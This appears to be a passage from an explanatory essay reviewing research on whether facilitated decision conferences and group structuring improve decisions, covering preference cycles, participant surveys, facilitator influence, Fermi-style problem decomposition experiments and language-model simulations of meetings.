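People can agree on a ranking without meta-agreement, because they can reach it for different reasons. Ottonelli and Porello therefore think that full agreement on a ranking may sometimes be easier than meta-agreement, and more respectful of people's different outlooks. They worry that a single dimension turns differences into opposition, and that anyone who doesn't fit it will seem irrational. Councillor C, for example, might have had a good reason for disliking the middle option. Perhaps C thinks a scheme for only some pupils marks them out as poor, so the council should either feed nearly everyone or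 spend the money on something else. Persuading C to rank the options by the number of pupils fed would then remove the cycle by hiding an attribute that the council had missed.

This is a strong objection to treating meta-agreement as an easy substitute for consensus, but it doesn't contradict the poll results, in which preferences became more single-peaked even though agreement on first choices usually fell. Ottonelli and Porello accept that discussion could make preferences single-peaked without meta-agreement. Participants may, for instance, have copied the rankings of politicians they trusted without sharing a concept of the issue. List and colleagues doubt that copying explains the whole effect, because the effect was larger among people who knew more.

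A later simulation study suggests that discussion may not reliably help. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021) simulated groups whose members could rank options as equal. When such ties are allowed, single-peaked preferences don't guarantee a coherent result, but *single-plateaued* preferences do. These allow a person to tie several neighbouring options for first place. Discussion tended to bring the simulated groups closer to single-plateaued preferences, whether or not they reached meta-agreement. But when members were strongly biased towards their own opinions, discussion tended to create cycles instead of removing them.

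The simulations don't show how often real people are that stubborn. A facilitator could check for this in a particular group by collecting private rankings before and after the discussion. If fewer rankings fit a single line afterwards, or a cycle has appeared, more discussion of the same kind may make the vote harder to settle.

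## How strong is the evidence that facilitated structuring works?

Most researchers who have evaluated decision conferences asked participants afterwards what they thought of the meeting. De Gooyert, Rouwette and colleagues criticized this reliance on self-assessment. Participants' answers can concern four outcomes, and good evidence for one may be weak evidence for another.

| Outcome | What it would mean for the council | What would show it |
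|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Councillors found the meeting useful | Their own ratings |
| Shared understanding | They would describe the options, attributes and arrows in the same way | Descriptions they write separately |
| Commitment to act | Officers carry out the plan even when it costs their department money | What they do over the following months |
| Quality of the decision | Fewer children go hungry than under the option the council would otherwise have chosen | A comparison with similar decisions made in another way |

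Newham's committee understood its model well enough to be shocked by the results, but later funded the services that the model had left out. *How Effective Are Decision Analyses?* (Schilling, Oeser and Schaub, 2007) similarly separates the quality of the process, the quality of the model's results and the long-term consequences, and concentrates on the first two.

### Better than an ordinary meeting?

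*The Effectiveness of a Facilitated Group Decision Support System (Decision Conferencing)* (Chun, 1992) reports a postal survey of participants in 22 decision conferences, run by Peterson in the United States and by LSE and ICL in Britain. The 142 managers in the main analysis rated the conferences above conventional meetings on every criterion. They were especially positive about the quality of the decision, the focus on goals and the efficient use of time, and less positive about implementation and accountability for the decision.

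The study included no conventional meetings, so the managers were comparing the conferences with their memories of other meetings. A conference also gives a problem two or three days, careful preparation and the attention of senior people, and an ordinary meeting might do better with the same advantages. Phillips, who ran some of the conferences, helped shape the study, and ICL paid for part of it. Nobody involved had a reason to want the lower scores for implementation, so those scores are more persuasive than the praise.

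McCartt and Rohrbaugh (1995), in *Managerial Openness to Change and the Introduction of GDSS*, surveyed participants in 26 conferences hosted by the State University of New York to learn why some conferences go better than others. Participants reported the most benefit when their organisation was flexible and open to the method, when fewer people attended, and when they believed they had made important decisions. The successful meetings also combined a clear focus on the task with full participation.

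The survey compares more successful decision conferences only with less successful ones, and the same people rated both how the meeting went and how much good it did. Someone who enjoyed the two days might rate everything highly. A flexible organisation might also benefit from almost any new way of running a meeting, so the survey is better evidence about where decision conferences suit people than about whether they work.

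Schilling (2007), in *The contribution of socio-technical decision analysis to strategy development processes*, applied two measures to six case studies. Participants rated decision analysis above their organisation's existing decision processes on all eight dimensions measured. Decision analysis also increased *group alignment*, broadly the extent to which members work towards the same goals. Relatively inexperienced analysts ran the process successfully, which suggests it doesn't depend on a few gifted practitioners. The main weaknesses were in how participants exchanged information, and Schilling proposed bringing in outside experts.

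Six cases is a small sample, and participants were again judging a new process against one they already knew. Alignment is a more useful measure than satisfaction, but a group can align on a mistake. Suppose three councillors put the chance that automatic enrolment will succeed at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and the evidence supports 0.5. If they all leave the meeting saying 0.7, they are perfectly aligned, but their average has moved from 0.5 to 0.7 and is now wrong.

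### Understanding the plan and wanting to carry it out

Advocates of decision conferencing usually claim that building the model gives participants a shared understanding, which then commits them to act. Wood tested this in *A study of the perception of the impact of modeling ...* (2004), a doctoral thesis at Curtin University. She surveyed people from seven conferences in local and regional government in northern England, nearly all of them about dividing a budget. Several months after the meetings, 68 people gave usable answers on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). In the table, scores of 1 to 3 count as disagreement and 5 to 7 as agreement.

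| Statement | Disagreed | Neutral | Agreed | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We reached a shared understanding by the end | 3 | 8 | 57 | 5.57 |
| Just afterwards, I felt committed to the outcomes | 16 | 7 | 45 | 4.96 |
| I feel committed to the outcomes now | 19 | 8 | 41 | 4.71 |
| Just afterwards, I was sure we had made the right decision | 21 | 10 | 37 | 4.50 |

Almost everyone thought the group had reached a shared understanding, but nearly a third were not sure it had made the right decision. Asking only about understanding would have made these conferences look much more successful than asking about the decision.

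People who rated the modelling highly also tended to report more shared understanding (a correlation of 0.62), and people who reported more shared understanding tended to score higher on two measures of commitment (0.57 and 0.58). Ratings of the modelling account statistically for just under 40 per cent of the variation in shared understanding, which in turn accounts for about a third of the variation in commitment. Wood concluded that other factors must matter too.

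Even these links may not be causal. Suppose people's answers about modelling and understanding each correlated at 0.79 with their general opinion of the meeting, and were otherwise unrelated. The two answers would then correlate at 0.79 × 0.79 = 0.62, even if modelling had done nothing to increase understanding. Some of the questions about modelling were also partly about whether it had helped people understand, so the wording may have created part of the link.

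Wood's interviews with 24 participants from two councils are more revealing. At the first council, which expected to cut its budget, the firm that ran the conference reported that participants were committed to the result, but most of those Wood interviewed were not. At the second, all 12 interviewees expressed some commitment, but they were unlikely to use the process again because people outside the room had seen it as exclusive and as a threat to the council's usual ways of making decisions.

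The interviews also showed that people meant different things by commitment. One participant scored as highly committed on the questionnaire, yet gave the outcome only 2 out of 7 when asked whether it was the best available in the circumstances. He was committed to his job and would have carried out whatever the council decided. Wood found the same attitude among chief officers at both councils. They would presumably have scored just as highly without a conference, so she suggests measuring the change in commitment from before the conference to after it.

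Neither council offers a clean test of agreeing on structure. At the first, officers had prepared the options and criteria, and the councillors joined only on the second day, to evaluate them. Their absence from the earlier discussion might explain why so few participants were committed. But members of the second group did express commitment, even though they also worked from bids that officers had prepared, with criteria from a previous conference.

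### Do groups reach better answers?

The decision scientist Robert Clemen set a much higher standard in 2008. According to *Analysis Placebo*, he would call a method "strongly effective" if it measurably improved the results people care about, such as by raising investment returns or reducing industrial accidents. None of the participant surveys comes close to meeting that standard.

Showing that decision conferences lead to better outcomes would be hard, because outcomes depend on luck as well as on the quality of the decision. Suppose half of an organisation's major decisions succeed after ordinary meetings and 60 per cent succeed after decision conferences. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need nearly 400 decisions of each kind. They would also have to assign decisions to the two methods at random, because organisations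 might otherwise reserve conferences for their hardest problems.

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by using problems with known answers. Reagan-Cirincione did so in *Improving the Accuracy of Group Judgment* (1994), which combined facilitation, modelling and information technology. Each person first stated how much weight various predictors deserved and how they related to the answer, then gave an overall judgement on each of 25 cases. A computer worked out the weights implied by those judgements. Someone might, for example, say that one predictor deserved 60 per cent of the weight but make judgements that implied 40 per cent. People reconciled the two versions on their own before showing them to the group.

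The group then discussed the differences, agreed on its own weights, judged 25 cases and saw the same kind of feedback. It did this twice before settling on a final rule. These small groups significantly outperformed their best members. This is a demanding comparison because a group that identified its best member and copied their answers would only have matched that member.

The result is some of the best evidence that a facilitated process can improve judgement, but it doesn't show which part of the process helped. Groups had more rounds of practice and feedback than individuals did, which might explain some of the gain. The group also doesn't decide which predictors matter in any of the 11 steps, so the experiment tested how well people use a structure more than how well they create one.

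More recent experiments looked at groups without a facilitator. In *Collective problem decomposition drives the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2025) had 500 people in Argentina estimate quantities separately and then discuss some of them in online groups of four. On a scale adjusted for how widely the answers to each question varied, the error was 1.18 for the average of a group's initial estimates and 0.72 for the answer the group agreed on after discussion.

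Groups tended to do better when they broke the problem into parts, a method named after the physicist Enrico Fermi. For example, a group might estimate the height of the Eiffel Tower by imagining a building with 100 floors, each 3.5 metres high, which gives 350 metres. This is a small version of structuring, because the group agrees on what the answer depends on before filling in the numbers.

In another of their experiments, 80 people used the Fermi method in groups of four and 80 used it alone. Both sets improved their estimates, but those in groups improved more, by 0.58 standard deviations. Everyone used the same method, so this comparison is better evidence that working together helps than the BARD trial is.

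These studies apply mainly to the probabilities that expert panels supply. A council can't look up the correct weight for children's health or a complete list of the options it should have considered. Separate experiments show that prompts help individuals think of more options and objectives, but the experiments didn't follow groups through to a decision.

### How much depends on the facilitator?

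Participants in Chun's study rated decision conferences differently depending on who ran them. To reduce the effect of differences between companies, he also compared the ratings of 45 managers at one company, ICL, who had worked with one of two facilitators. But these managers attended different meetings about different problems, and their ratings couldn't show whether another facilitator would have led them to different options or attributes.

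Papamichail, Alves and colleagues (2007), in *Facilitation practices in decision workshops*, used a more suitable design. They organised and video-recorded four workshops on the same hypothetical scenario, each with a different facilitator, and focused on the early stages, when a group identifies the main issues. They aimed to find good practice, so they did not measure how far the four structures differed. With only one workshop per facilitator, any difference could also have come from the participants.

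Each facilitator would have to work with several groups to separate the facilitator's influence from the group's. If two groups with the same facilitator typically shared eight of their ten attributes, and two groups with different facilitators shared only five, the facilitators would probably be responsible for much of the gap. If both figures were five, groups with the same facilitator would differ as much as groups with different ones.

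Facilitators have opportunities to influence the structure. *Examining Group Facilitation In Situ* (Franco and Nielsen, 2018) analysed recordings of four real workshops with management and development teams. It focused on *formulations*, in which a facilitator restates what people have said, and found three distinct sets that mattered to how the workshops unfolded. For example, if a parent describes the embarrassment of applying for free meals, a facilitator could summarise this as "a problem with the forms" or "a problem with shame". The first summary suggests simplifying the form, while the second might lead the group to add an attribute. A study of four workshops can show how this happens, but not how often it changes a decision.

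### Simulated participants

Heller and colleagues (2025) simulated decision conferences using language models instead of people, and tested how well six models detected agreement. With simulation, researchers could repeat the same meeting thousands of times and change only one feature, which is impossible with a management team.

Results from groups simulated with language models show little about human groups, even if the models detect agreement perfectly. A simulated finance director has no budget to protect and no colleagues to work with afterwards, and researchers can't check six months later whether she carried out the plan. Language models are also trained on what people write about meetings, so a simulated group may behave the way those accounts suggest it should.

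Agreement in a conversation is also a flawed test of success, because a transcript doesn't record objections that people kept to themselves. Wood had to interview participants at the first council privately to find out that most of them weren't committed. A transcript of the conference might have given much the same impression as the facilitators' optimistic report.

Language models may be more useful for studying what real people say. *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Charreau and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the Argentine research, used five models to rate how far groups of people had broken their problems into parts. The ratings correlated strongly with those of human readers and predicted how accurate the groups were. Researchers could use a similar method on transcripts of decision conferences, perhaps to record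 when each option or attribute first came up and who suggested it.

### Has anyone tested the order?

None of these studies isolates the effect of agreeing on structure before numbers. The surveys evaluated complete conferences, so their results also reflect the facilitator, the model, the preparation and the time away from the office.

*Navigating complex public issues* describes a University of Utah study as the first known formal field experiment to compare approaches to facilitating dialogue between several parties. The paper advises groups to agree on their criteria and methods early, especially where there is conflict. But because the two approaches compared also differed in other ways, the study can't isolate the effect of the order of the steps. It also can't show whether either approach is better than having no facilitator.

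Reagan-Cirincione's successful process started with numbers, as everyone assigned weights and judged 25 cases before the group discussed anything. This shows that early numbers needn't ruin a group's judgement when people produce them privately and expect to revise them. We can't conclude that numbers should come first in a decision conference, because the predictors seem to have been settled in advance and no group worked in the opposite order.

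Another experiment by Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues comes closest to testing the effect of order. They randomly assigned half of 60 four-person groups to break each problem into parts and calculate a new answer, and the other half to share their initial estimates and combine them however they liked. The groups that broke problems down had errors 0.26 standard deviations lower. If errors were normally distributed, a randomly chosen answer from one of these groups would be better than one from the other groups about 57 per cent of the time.

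The statistical evidence for this difference was modest (p = 0.04). The test also appears to have treated each group's answers to different questions as independent, although they came from the same four people. That would make the result look somewhat more certain than it is.

Everyone in both conditions had already given private estimates, and the groups told to share their numbers were never asked to build a structure. The experiment therefore compared having a shared structure with not having one. It suggests that a group with some initial figures will do better by working out what the answer depends on than by bargaining over the figures. According to ScienceAlert, the researchers caution that they tested only numerical estimates and that other kinds of group decision might differ.

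A proper test of whether order matters would have half the groups agree on options, attributes and arrows before giving any numbers, and the other half start with rough numbers and then build the structure. All groups would need the same problem and the same amount of time, and each facilitator would need to work in both orders. Members could write down their own rankings and descriptions of the problem before and after, so that researchers wouldn't have to take the group's word that it agreed.

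If the effect were as small as 0.26 standard deviations, researchers would need about 230 groups in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. That is about ten times the total number of groups in either Chun's study or McCartt and Rohrbaugh's. Short online exercises would make it practical to recruit that many groups, but participants wouldn't have to carry out their decisions, so the results would provide little evidence about commitment.
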